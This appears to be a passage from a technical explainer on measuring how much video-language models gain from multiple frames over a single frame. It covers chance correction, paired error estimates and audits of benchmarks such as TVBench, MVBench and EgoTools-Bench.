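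Sending the frame as an image can have the opposite effect, because some models process images in finer detail than video frames. Molmo2 merges patches in smaller blocks for images, so a picture gets 2.25 times as many tokens as it would as a video frame. The difference is larger for InternVideo2.5, which reduces each group of four video frames from 1,024 tokens to 64. Hanif and colleagues sent it the last frame of each GRIP-V clip as an image, which skips this step, so the frame kept about 256 tokens instead of the 16 that would be its share in a video. On questions that don't require motion, the model scored 5 points higher with the last frame than with the whole clip. The extra detail is a likely reason, and it makes the rest of the video look less useful than it was.

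The tester also has to decide whether to keep the timestamp. If the last frame is marked "11.5 seconds", the model can tell roughly how long the clip is, which helps with questions about duration. Dropping the timestamp can lower accuracy simply because the input is unfamiliar, which is why Rahman keeps it. In GRIP-V, the clips have a clock drawn into the picture, so the model may still see the time even if the tester drops the timestamp.

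### Refusing and guessing

Some models decline to answer when given only one frame, as Hanif and colleagues saw in some replies from Google's Gemma models. Their scoring program counts a reply as wrong unless it starts with an option letter, so a refusal scores zero, while a blind guess would score 25% on average. If a model refuses 20% of the questions in the single-frame run and would otherwise have guessed, its accuracy drops by 5 points, and the measured gain from multiple frames rises by 5 points for reasons unrelated to temporal information.

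How often a model refuses to answer depends on the model and the type of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a test of whether VLMs combine several views of a scene, includes a run without images, in which Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B refused none. With refusals scored as wrong, Gemma could have got at most 2.3% on the spatial questions, far worse than a model that guessed.

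The prompt also affects how often a model answers. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) compares ten models on questions for which the video provides conclusive, partial or no evidence. With a plain prompt, most of the open-weight models answered nearly every question, even those with no evidence. A prompt that let them answer, guess or refuse made them refuse more of the questions with no evidence, but VideoLLaMA3-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B also refused more than half of those with partial evidence. A single frame often contains only partial evidence, so permission to refuse can lower a single-frame score even when the frame holds useful clues.

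*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, offers three ways to score refusals when testers remove the image. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 40 of the other 80 right:

- Strict scoring counts refusals as wrong and gives 40%.
- Conditional scoring leaves refused questions out and gives 50%. This flatters a model that refuses mainly the hard questions.
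- Imputed scoring fills in the accuracy that the model reaches on refused questions when the tester forces it to guess. If that is 30%, the total is 46%.

The benchmark's developers report all three, which shows how far the result depends on the scoring rule.

Forcing every model to guess would remove refusals, but the instruction itself can change the score. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares GPT-5.1's accuracy when asked about a missing image as if it were there with its accuracy when told that there is no image and that it should guess. Accuracy was lower with the instruction to guess on all three benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the model otherwise uses hidden patterns in the questions, and stops doing so once told the image is missing.

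A tester who adds "you have only one frame, so guess" to the single-frame prompt alone may lower that score and wrongly attribute the drop to missing temporal information. Using the same wording in every condition avoids this, and the tester can report refusals separately.

### Uses and risks of each choice

Extra single-frame runs take little time, so a tester can easily try several frame choices and report how far the results differ. On Video-MME, Brkic and colleagues' single-frame runs took at most 20 minutes per model, compared with five to seven hours at two frames per second.

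| Frame choice | What it tends to show | Good use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Starting state | Finding order questions that leak their answer | Shows which event came first; may score below the middle frame elsewhere |
| Middle | Typical scene | A default when there is only one run | Misses both the start and the outcome |
| Last | Outcome | Checking whether the end state is enough | Gives away totals and results; scores low where designers wrote the questions to defeat it |
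| Random | Average frame | Estimating what a typical frame is worth | One draw is weak evidence about any single question |
| Best, picked without the answer | Most relevant frame the selector can find | Testing whether one good frame would do | A poor selector misses the useful frame |
| Best, meaning any frame that gives the right answer | Upper limit | Finding questions that no single frame settles | Luck alone can reach 90% with eight frames and four options |
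| Best set against worst set | Effect of frame selection | Finding questions in long videos that depend on particular moments | Nearly blind to differences in short clips, and to order |

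## How is the loss from removing the other frames calculated?

The calculation starts with a few accuracy scores for the same model on the same questions. *EgoTools* (Tian, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a full set of these scores for EgoTools-Bench, which has 1,000 questions about how people use tools. The videos are first-person recordings, mostly from kitchens, and each question covers about four minutes of footage on average. Every question has eight options, so chance accuracy is 12.5%. The team tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with 64 frames in order, the same 64 frames shuffled, the middle frame alone, and no image.

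### From guessing to the full video

| Input | Accuracy (%) | Points added | Share of the 39.2 points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 12.5 | | |
| Text-only | 42.7 | 30.2 | 77% |
| Middle frame | 46.9 | 4.2 | 11% |
| 64 frames, shuffled | 49.3 | 2.4 | 6% |
| 64 frames, in order | 51.7 | 2.4 | 6% |

The multi-frame gain is *F* − *S*, where *F* is accuracy on the full video and *S* is accuracy on a single frame. It is 4.8 points. Of this, 2.4 points are the order gain, *F* − *R*, where *R* is accuracy on the shuffled video. The other 2.4 points, *R* − *S*, come from coverage, meaning the additional content in the other frames. The split is approximate because shuffled clips can also mislead the model.

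The 4.8-point loss is 9% of the model's full score, 12% of its score above chance, and 53% of the 9.0 points that the frames added to its text-only score. The 53% better reflects the model's use of the video, because the 12% depends more on the benchmark, where this model could earn most of its score without seeing any frames. Text-only accuracy was more than three times chance even though Tian and colleagues had screened the questions for ones that a model could answer from the text.

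The gains in the table also depend on the order in which frames are added. If the middle frame and some other frame both show which knife the cook picked up, the gain is counted under the middle frame because it comes first. If the other 63 frames had been added first, the middle frame would probably have added almost nothing. The 4.2 points therefore measure what one frame adds to the text, and don't mean that this frame held something the others lacked.

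All the scores must come from the same software set-up. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% in the main EgoTools test, which used video files instead of frames extracted beforehand. Subtracting the middle-frame score from that figure would give a gain of 3.1 points instead of 4.8. The 1.7-point difference between the two set-ups is more than half as large as the order gain.

### Ratios

Some researchers divide instead of subtracting. *TOMATO* (Shangguan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a video benchmark, proposed three metrics for checking whether questions need video. Multi-frame gain is *F*/*S* − 1, and frame order sensitivity is *F*/*R* − 1. The third, frame information disparity, concerns how unevenly the useful information is spread across frames. On EgoTools-Bench, multi-frame gain is 10.2% and frame order sensitivity is 4.9%.

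A ratio divides the gain by the starting score, which includes lucky guesses. Guessing scores an average of 50% on a two-option test and 12.5% on an eight-option test, so a 10-point gain from those scores gives a ratio of 20% on the first and 80% on the second. A paper's "multi-frame gain" may be a ratio or a difference, and readers can confuse the two because both appear as percentages.

Either way, the result applies only to the model and benchmark tested. *ORDO* (2026), which trains VLMs to use frame order, tested models on TOMATO with shuffled or reversed frames. On the same questions, this lowered the original models' scores by about 9 points and the trained models' scores by 24 to 30. The trained models scored within 2.3 points of the original models on the disturbed frames, so the order gain grew almost entirely because *F* rose.

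### Correcting for chance

Chance-adjusted accuracy removes the points that a model would get by guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with chance accuracy *b*. Its accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

On EgoTools-Bench, where guessing among eight options gives 12.5% accuracy, correcting for chance lowers the multi-frame score from 51.7% to 44.8% (39.2/87.5) and the middle-frame score from 46.9% to 39.3%. The multi-frame gain rises from 4.8 to 5.5 percentage points. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options, so a model that rules out six of the eight options and then guesses will appear to know some answers outright.

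The baseline *b* can be set higher than the guessing rate. In GRIP-V, the benchmark of computer-generated clips, some answer letters are slightly more common than others within a group of questions. A model that always picked the most common letter in each group would score 28.1%, against 25.6% for guessing. Hanif and colleagues use the higher figure, so that this strategy scores 0. They adjust each group separately before averaging, because the baseline differs from group to group. This adjustment lowers the score of the best model they tested, Qwen3.6-27B, from 55.6% to 38.2%.

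The following table applies the measures to three invented tests, each with a raw multi-frame gain of 10 points.

| Measure | Two options, 50% to 60% | Eight options, 12.5% to 22.5% | Four options, 85% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain, *F* − *S* | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ratio, *F*/*S* − 1 | 20% | 80% | 12% |
| Chance-adjusted gain, (*F* − *S*)/(1 − *b*) | 20 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Share of single-frame errors removed, (*F* − *S*)/(1 − *S*) | 20% | 11% | 67% |

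The eight-option test ranks far above the two-option test by the ratio, but below it by the chance-adjusted gain. The adjusted figures are easier to interpret. The extra frames let the model answer another 20% of the questions in the two-option test and another 11% in the eight-option test. Random guessing scores lower on the eight-option test, which inflates its ratio.

The last row matters when single-frame accuracy is already high. A model that gets 85% from one frame can gain at most 15 points, so a 10-point gain removes two thirds of its errors. Rahman's TempCompass scores for the 4B version of Molmo2 show the same effect. Going from one frame to the full video, meaning every frame the model could use, raised accuracy from 90.8% to 96.7% on questions about which action a clip shows, and from 43.2% to 53.3% on questions about speed. The raw gain was larger for speed, 10.1 points against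 5.9, but the full video removed 64% of the single-frame errors on actions and only 18% on speed.

The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. People who could replay the EgoTools videos as often as they liked scored 83.2%. The 4.8 points are 13% of the gap between the middle-frame score and human accuracy, compared with 9% of the gap between the middle-frame score and a perfect score.

### How much could be luck of the draw?

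A different set of 1,000 questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy score *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 1.6 points for 51.7% on 1,000 questions. About 95% of the time, the score should fall within two standard errors of the value that an unlimited supply of such questions would give.

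The full-video and middle-frame scores come from the same 1,000 questions, and a question that is easy with one frame is usually easy with 64. Most of the luck in the choice of questions therefore affects both scores equally and cancels when the tester subtracts them. If the scores came from two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of their difference would be larger, at 2.2 points, and the 95% range for the multi-frame gain would be 0.4 to 9.2 points.

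A paired comparison takes this into account by looking only at the questions on which the two runs differ. Let *u* be the share of questions that the model gets right with the full video and wrong with one frame, and *d* the share that go the other way. The multi-frame gain is *u* − *d*, and its standard error is

√((*u* + *d* − (*u* − *d*)²)/*n*).

Tian and colleagues give no error bars or counts of changed answers, but two possible cases show how the 95% range depends on *u* and *d*. If *u* is 12.4% and *d* is 7.6%, the gain is 4.8 points with a standard error of 1.4, and the range is 2.0 to 7.6. If *u* is 7.4% and *d* is 2.6%, the gain is the same but the range narrows to 2.9 to 6.7. The gain is clearly above zero in both cases.

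The order gain of 2.4 points is less certain. It is distinguishable from zero only if fewer than about 15% of the questions switched between right and wrong when the team shuffled the frames. *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (2026) measured how often answers change after a much smaller change to the input. When the researchers moved the sampling times by half the gap between frames, a model given 24 frames changed 13.3% of its answers, and one given 8 frames changed 18.2%. Some of those changes were from one wrong answer to another, so fewer switched between right and wrong, but 15% switching after a shuffle is still not implausible.

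One random order can hurt a model more than another, so results from shuffled frames vary. Rahman repeated his shuffled runs with three random orders and found standard deviations of up to 1.2 points. He treats overall differences below about 2.5 points as noise, and the EgoTools order gain falls just below that threshold.

Answers to questions about the same video also tend to be right or wrong together, for instance when the lighting is poor, so treating them as independent makes the standard error too small. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark on what people in first-person videos are doing and why, accounts for this with a clustered bootstrap. This method draws as many source videos as the original set contains, at random and with repeats, and recalculates the gain from all their questions. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Each draw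 includes both the full-video and the single-frame answers to a question, so the comparison stays paired.

### Reading the four tracks

Tian and colleagues sort their questions into four tracks. Affordance and causality questions are about why someone chose a tool and what it did. Perception and grounding questions are about visible facts, such as which tool is in use. Procedural questions are about the steps of a task, and spatial questions are about the positions of hands, tools and objects.

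| Track | Questions | Text-only | Middle frame | Shuffled | In order | Multi-frame gain | Order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordance and causality | 363 | 39.0 | 44.7 | 45.5 | 47.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Perception and grounding | 236 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 50.0 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Procedural dynamics | 222 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| Spatial reasoning | 179 | 47.8 | 45.7 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 11.9 | 1.1 |

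Adding pictures to the text helps most on perception questions, where the gain is 13.9 points. The middle frame accounts for 9.8 of those points. On procedural and spatial questions, the middle frame does no better than the text alone. The model evidently gets little information from one moment of a four-minute clip about how a task unfolds or where things end up.

The spatial gain of 11.9 points is about 21 questions. Even the unpaired calculation, which gives a wider 95% range, puts the gain between 1.6 and 22.2 points, so it is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The middle frame scored 2.1 points lower than text alone, so the video's gain over text alone is 9.8 points.

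Tian and colleagues conclude that spatial questions often require the model to combine evidence from across the clip. The small order gain fits this, since shuffling the frames lowered the score by only 1.1 points. But the results would look the same if the model needed just one frame, showing the right object at the right moment, and that frame was rarely the middle one. Their conclusion gets some support from the 100 spatial questions they generated from 3D tracking data, which are about movement and changes of state that are hard to tell from any single frame. To settle the matter, someone would need to rerun the spatial questions with the best single frame instead of the middle one.

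The gains from frame order are too small to rank the tracks by their sensitivity to order. The gain is 3.2 points on procedural questions, which Tian and colleagues call the most sensitive, and 2.6 points on perception questions. These gains correspond to about seven and six questions. The counts are rough because the track scores, weighted by track size, differ from the overall scores by up to half a point.

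### Labelling single questions

Researchers often want to know how many questions need the video and which ones they are. The simplest way to identify them is to label each question that the model gets right with the full video and wrong with one frame. Rahman calls such questions motion-dependent. The share of questions with this label is *u* from the paired comparison, so it is larger than the multi-frame gain whenever the model gets some other questions right with one frame and wrong with the full video.

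Lucky guesses explain part of the excess. For example, a model might take a hypothetical test of 1,000 four-option questions and guess independently whenever it doesn't know the answer.

| What the model needs | Questions | Right with the video | Right with one frame | Right with the video, wrong with one frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame is enough | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| The full video | 200 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
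| Can't answer either way | 400 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 550 | 225 |

The model can't answer 75 of the 225 labelled questions at all. They were labelled because it guessed right with the full video and wrong with one frame, which happens with probability 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. Of the 200 questions that do need the video, 50 are unlabelled because the model guessed them correctly from one frame.

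The model answers another 75 of the unanswerable questions correctly with one frame and incorrectly with the video. Subtracting these from the 225 with the opposite result gives 150, which is the multi-frame gain of 15 points. Dividing by 0.75 to adjust for chance gives 20%, exactly the share of questions that need the video. A tester can therefore estimate how many questions need the video much more reliably than they can identify which ones. Here too, a gain of zero would not show that one frame is enough, since the model may also fail with the video.

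Real models' guesses are rarely this independent, so the share of lucky labels varies. The number of questions a model answers correctly with one frame but incorrectly with several roughly indicates how common lucky switches are, although the extra frames may really have confused the model in a few cases.

Rahman's check with the middle frame shows that the label also depends on which frame is used. On the TVBench questions labelled using the first frame, Molmo2-4B answered 18% of its 396 correctly from the middle frame, and Qwen3-VL-4B answered 41% of its 355 correctly. These questions have two or four options, so guessing would give between 25% and 50%. The Qwen result could be mostly luck, or the middle frame may have shown what the first one didn't. Molmo2's 18% is below chance, which suggests that it often repeated its earlier wrong answer.

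A label based on a model's own successes also inflates that model's later score. In the invented test, the model scores 100% on the 225 labelled questions by definition. If it guessed again, it would get about 169 right, or 75%. Rahman guarded against this by choosing questions with one family of models and testing the other family on them, and his main finding held up. Other precautions are to repeat each run with the options in a new order, or to use minimal pairs and credit the model only when it gets both videos right.

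## How much of today's benchmark scores can one frame earn?

The 20 tasks in the MVBench benchmark are meant to require temporal reasoning over the whole clip. *Lost in Time* (Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do by giving models one random frame of each clip, no picture at all, shuffled frames, or the video in reverse. It also tested one model under the same conditions on NExT-QA, where Buch and colleagues had tried their one-frame probe. The table gives accuracy in percent.

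| Input | MVBench: GPT-4o | MVBench: Gemini 1.5 Pro | MVBench: Tarsier-34B | NExT-QA: Tarsier-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27.3 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 20.0 |
| Text-only | 34.8 | 38.2 | 35.7 | 47.6 |
| One random frame | 47.8 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 71.3 |
| Reversed video | not reported | 53.1 | 67.7 | 77.6 |
| Shuffled video | not reported | 56.8 | 61.2 | 78.5 |
| Full video | 49.1 | 60.5 | 67.6 | 79.0 |

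On MVBench, GPT-4o scored 94% as many points above chance from one random frame as from the full video. The figure was 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 44% for Tarsier-34B, an open model built for describing videos. On NExT-QA, the figure for Tarsier-34B was 87%.

GPT-4o's share is so high partly because the model made poor use of the video. Tarsier scored 18.5 points more on the same clips, so the other frames contained much useful information that GPT-4o missed. Tarsier's one-frame score may be too low, since its training data had five times as much video as images. On questions about fine differences in pose, it got 22.5% from one frame, worse than guessing, while GPT-4o got 53.0%. The multi-frame gain on one benchmark ran from 1.3 to 22.5 points, depending on the model.

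Dropping the answer options doesn't solve the problem. Cores and colleagues also tested benchmarks with open-ended questions, where a second language model judges each reply. On MSVD-QA, one of these benchmarks, GPT-4o with a single frame scored 60.6% when GPT-3.5 was the judge and 75.3% when Llama 3 was. Tarsier with the full video scored 80.3% and 78.3%. The gap between one frame and the full video was about 20 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 3 points with Llama 3.

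### The rules behind TVBench

Cores and colleagues kept the multiple-choice format and built their own benchmark, TVBench, to avoid the faults they had found. The full version has ten tasks, one more than the version Rahman used, and chance accuracy is 33.3%. They followed three rules:

- Every wrong option must be plausible for someone who has seen a still. An MVBench question about a change of scene from a prison to a bus offered "From work to the gym" as a wrong answer, which any frame rules out. TVBench offers the same two scenes in the opposite order.
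- The wording must not give the answer away. TVBench fills fixed templates and, in many tasks, uses the same options for every question, with the right answers spread evenly. In MVBench's counting task, the answer was 3 for 90 of 200 questions. GPT-4o chose 3 for 88 of them without seeing anything and scored 44.0%, close to the 46.5% that Tarsier got from the videos.
- General knowledge must not be enough. TVBench leaves out questions about television series, whose plots and characters a model may know from its training.

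The first rule works against a random frame, because that frame shows the prison or the bus but not which came first. The first frame can still give away the answer, as it did in Rahman's TempCompass run.

With one random frame, GPT-4o scored 35.8% on TVBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro 36.3% and Tarsier-34B 35.0%, all within 3 points of chance. Most models also did badly with the full video. GPT-4o reached 39.9%, and only five model families passed 50%, with Tarsier-34B highest at 55.5%.

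A low one-frame score means little when the full-video score is almost as low. On TIMEBench, the benchmark presented in *TIME* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), VideoLLaMA 2 scored below chance with one frame, but it also scored below chance with the whole video (27.4%, where chance was 28.3%). TVBench had the same weakness in 2024 for every model near chance. Its questions might have needed the whole clip, or they might have been too hard for the models even with the whole clip.

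### TVBench in November 2026

In November 2026, the TVBench team added results for newer models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 87.4% and Gemini 4 Argon 86.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86.7%. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reached 79.1%. Adjusted for chance, the top score rose from 33% for Tarsier-34B in 2024 to 81% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The comparison is approximate because the benchmark shrank from 2,654 questions to 2,525 and the models sample frames differently.

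Of the new runs, only those of the small LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 models, at 40% to 42%, come close to guessing. The paper's abstract still says that most recent models perform about as well as guessing, which was a fair summary of 2024. The new scores also settle the doubt about the questions' difficulty, since models can answer most of them when they have the video.

It is less certain that one frame is still useless on TVBench, because the update has no new single-frame or shuffled runs. A model that gets 87% from the video might also find clues in a still that GPT-4o missed. More recently, *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on a sample of up to 300 TVBench questions. The model scored 37% from text alone, 37% with the middle frame added and 50% with 32 frames.

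### Sorting questions by what they need

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, sorted the questions of seven existing benchmarks instead of writing new ones. Their procedure, VBenchComp, relies on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

1. Both models get the question and options without the video. If both are right, the question is text-answerable.
2. For the remaining questions, both models get the frames in order and then in two random orders. If both are right every time, the question is "semantic", meaning that unordered frames are enough.
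3. If either model is right with the frames in order and wrong after shuffling, the question is "temporal".
4. Everything else goes into a group called "others", which includes questions that are too hard for both models or that need the sound.

| Benchmark | Questions | Text-answerable (%) | Semantic (%) | Temporal (%) | Others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 34.8 | 37.6 | 8.7 | 18.8 |
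| EgoSchema | 500 | 26.6 | 36.4 | 9.0 | 28.0 |
| Video-MME | 2,700 | 31.1 | 30.0 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| Perception Test | 19,140 | 19.0 | 32.8 | 16.3 | 31.9 |
| LongVideoBench | 1,337 | 27.1 | 23.0 | 17.6 | 32.2 |
| MLVU | 2,174 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 17.6 | 24.2 |
| LVBench | 1,549 | 9.0 | 20.7 | 22.9 | 47.3 |

VBenchComp does not test models on a single frame, and a semantic question may need one frame or many. Still, a question that both models can answer from one frame should usually fall into one of the first two groups. These groups make up 72% of NExT-QA but only 30% of LVBench, whose videos are very long. Those figures are therefore rough upper limits on the share of questions these two models could answer from one frame.

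The temporal share is probably too high. If neither model can answer a four-option question and both guess afresh each time, there is about a one in four chance that at least one of them will be right with ordered frames and wrong after both shuffles, which makes the question count as temporal. This happens less often if the models repeat their guesses. A semantic label requires six right answers in a row, so guessing almost never produces one.

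Feng and colleagues use the groups to explain differences between models. On EgoSchema, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 65.8% and LLaVA-Video-7B scored 61.8%. Qwen2-VL's lead was largest on text-answerable questions (85.0% to 72.2%), and the two models were about level on semantic questions. LLaVA-Video led on temporal questions, 46.7% to 37.8%, but there were only 45 of these, so its lead was four answers.

### An audit of 115 benchmarks

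Song and colleagues published a much wider audit in October 2026. They counted 605 video benchmarks from the previous five years and kept 115 that were public, in English, multiple-choice and usable without sound. They drew up to 300 questions from each. The reference score was that of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash given 32 frames, or 128 on long-video benchmarks where 32 left it near chance.

They then attacked each benchmark at five levels, each giving the attackers more information than the last. A benchmark breaks at the first level where the best attacker so far comes within 5 percentage points of the reference.

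| Level | What the attackers get at this level | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options without the question | 17 |
| Text | The question and options | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions from the benchmark, with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | The middle frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Unbroken | | 38 |

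Attackers broke 35 of the 115 benchmarks without seeing any images. In ExAct, a benchmark of expert comments on physical skills, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 picked the right comment for 240 of 300 questions using only the answer options. One right answer stood out because it contained the word "participant", while the four wrong ones contained "player".

The 5-point tolerance is about the margin of error for a score on 300 questions. A tolerance of 3 points leaves 45 benchmarks unbroken, while 8 points leaves 19. A fixed tolerance is also lenient when the reference model does poorly. If Gemini 3.5 Flash beats chance by less than 5 points on a benchmark, that benchmark breaks at the first level almost automatically.

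#### The middle frame

The single-frame results cover the 78 benchmarks that passed the first three levels and had all the necessary scores. With only the middle frame, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored within 5 points of the reference on 8 of them. On the median benchmark, it scored 3.3 points higher than with text alone.

One frame was least likely to be enough on these 78 benchmarks. A model with one frame also has the question and options, so the 30 benchmarks that broke at the options or text level would normally break with one frame too. Together with the 8, they make up about a third of the 115.

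The 3.3 points may understate what the frame contributes. The text-only score appears to be the higher of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and Claude Opus 5's scores, but only Gemini 3.5 Flash got the frame. The audit also tested only the middle frame.

How often benchmarks broke at the frame level depended on what they test. Of the 45 that mostly test perception, 17 broke, compared with only 1 of the 18 that mostly test understanding of time. Five of the seven that mainly test object identity broke.

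#### Captions in place of frames

Written captions did better than the middle frame. A small captioning model described each of the 32 frames in one short sentence, without seeing the question or the other frames. Claude Opus 5 then answered from the 32 sentences. It came within 5 points of the reference on 23 of the 78 benchmarks and beat the reference on 9.

One NExT-QA question asks why a blade stopped moving, and the options are a baby, a flat battery, a man, a lady or a girl. The captions describe a man in a garden with a small drone, and none mentions a baby, a lady or a girl. Given the captions, Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the man, but with a single frame it chose the battery.

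Captions cover 32 moments in the right order, so their success is evidence about coverage and only weak evidence about what one frame can do. Part of that success also comes from the model reading the captions, Claude Opus 5, which is stronger than the model that set the reference. When Song and colleagues also used Claude Opus 5 for the reference, the number of benchmarks that broke at the frame level fell from 27 to 22.

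#### Older and newer benchmarks

Among benchmarks released up to 2024, 19% broke when models were shown no picture, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. The audit suggests that language models, which now write many of the questions, leave clues in the text. That is plausible, but the older group has only 26 benchmarks, five of which broke, so the gap could be due to chance.

### How many frames is a full video?

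A one-frame score can come close to the reference score because the reference score is low. In an hour-long video, 32 evenly spaced frames are almost two minutes apart. To measure how much this sampling leaves out, Song and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 between 32 and 600 frames on 30 benchmarks whose videos average at least five minutes. The table shows percent accuracy on eight of them.

| Benchmark | 32 frames | 128 | 512 | 600 |
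|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeScope | 64 | 78 | 89 | 91 |
| VideoEval-Pro | 55 | 67 | 76 | 76 |
| LVBench | 57 | 64 | 74 | 75 |
| MLVU | 75 | 86 | 87 | 87 |
| Video-MME | 81 | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| Video-MMMU | 81 | 80 | 81 | 83 |
| HourVideo | 25 | 26 | 26 | 23 |
| FineBench | 63 | 63 | 56 | 56 |

In the audit, 18 of the 30 benchmarks gained at least 5 points from larger frame budgets, and 9 were still gaining at 600 frames. Between 512 and 600 frames, however, only LongTimeScope, a harder relative of TimeScope, rose by 5 points or more. In a separate run with smaller images and up to 1,024 frames, only TimeScope and LongTimeScope kept improving beyond 512.

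Testing Claude Opus 5 on LVBench with at most 32 frames would have underestimated its full-video score, and therefore the loss from using one frame, by 18 points. On Video-MME, the error would have been 4 points. On HourVideo, the model's score stayed near the 20% expected from chance at every frame budget, so we can't tell from these results whether more frames would help a model that could do the task.

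### Taking out what the text gives away

In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on 600 Video-MME questions to measure how much of a single-frame score comes from the words and how much from the picture. Each model received a black screen, one frame repeated for the length of the video, and the full video. The table shows the scores of six models, in percent.

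| Model | Black screen | One frame | Full video | Added by one frame | Added by the other frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3 | 42.5 | 63.0 | 9.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7 | 48.2 | 70.3 | 10.5 | 22.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1 | 44.3 | 63.8 | 9.2 | 19.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 31.2 | 42.0 | 58.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 34.2 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7 | 48.8 | 51.4 | 8.1 | 2.6 |

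Two very large models, which Lee had compressed to save memory, scored no better with the video than with the black screen. For the other fourteen, one frame added between 5 and 13 points, and for eleven of them the remaining frames added more than the first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 42.5% with one frame, two thirds of its full-video score, but it scored 33.3% with the black screen.

The same correction changes part of the 2024 audit of MVBench. GPT-4o scored 84.0% on the scene-transition questions from one random frame, but this isn't strong evidence of a static shortcut, because the wording of the questions reveals the answer. On a smaller sample of such questions, Lee found 86% accuracy with a black screen. On questions about changes of state, the black-screen score was only 28%.

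Across all 20 MVBench tasks, models in the 2024 audit scored higher with one frame than with text alone, by 13.0 points for GPT-4o, 10.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 9.4 for Tarsier-34B.

As models improve, they can answer more benchmark questions from the text alone. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on three benchmarks without any video. Video-MME's designers had tried to remove questions that the leading model of the day could answer without video.

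| Model | Video-MME (%) | Video-MMMU (%) | MMVU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough to answer 40% to 60% of the questions, but that range includes lucky guesses. After adjusting for chance, the share for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 44% on Video-MME, 57% on Video-MMMU and 54% on MMVU. For GPT-5 on Video-MME it is 31%, the same share that VBenchComp found with two older models.

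A model can answer a video question correctly without relying on the video in four ways. The question may give away the answer, as when it asks how decorating a cookie changes it and one option is that it becomes more colourful. The model may use general knowledge, such as that people climb down cliffs on ropes. It may rule out implausible options, such as pouring cooking oil onto the floor. Or it may guess correctly by imagining a typical video, such as one of a cat grooming itself.

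A text-only score from an older model is therefore no use for correcting a newer model's single-frame score. Both have to come from the same model, as they do in the diagnostic runs that Song and colleagues made with Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Benchmark | Text-only (%) | Middle frame (%) | 32 frames (%) | Added by the middle frame | Added by the other frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAViAR (accidents) | 26 | 73 | 71 | 47 | −2 |
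| MMWorld | 53 | 67 | 68 | 14 | 1 |
| NExT-QA | 46 | 72 | 81 | 26 | 9 |
| EgoSchema | 36 | 59 | 78 | 23 | 19 |
| MVBench | 31 | 48 | 66 | 17 | 18 |
| LongVideoBench | 37 | 39 | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| Video-MME | 40 | 42 | 66 | 2 | 24 |

One frame gave nearly all of the score gain from visual input on CAViAR and MMWorld, about half on MVBench, and almost none on the two benchmarks with long videos. Each benchmark had at most 300 questions, so differences of 2 or 3 points could be noise.

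The Video-MME row conflicts with Lee's figures for the same model, Qwen3-VL. The text-only scores agree, at 40% and 40.7%, but Lee measured a multi-frame gain of 2.6 points, while the audit found 24. He concluded that the model takes almost everything from a single frame and gains little from combining several. That is hard to accept as a general property of the model, since it scored 66% with 32 frames in the audit. Lee's small gain may come from his set-up, because the two studies used different questions and he sampled one frame every four seconds, while the audit spread 32 over the whole video.

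## When more frames help, does their order matter or only what they show?

The extra frames in a full video add both coverage and order, and the order gain estimates how much the order contributed. Their relative contributions vary with the question, the benchmark and the model.

### Gains by type of question

Rahman ran TempCompass under all four conditions and compared its five question types. The table gives the accuracy of Molmo2-4B in percent. The single-frame condition uses the first frame of the video.

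| Question type | Blank frames | One frame | Shuffled | Full video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
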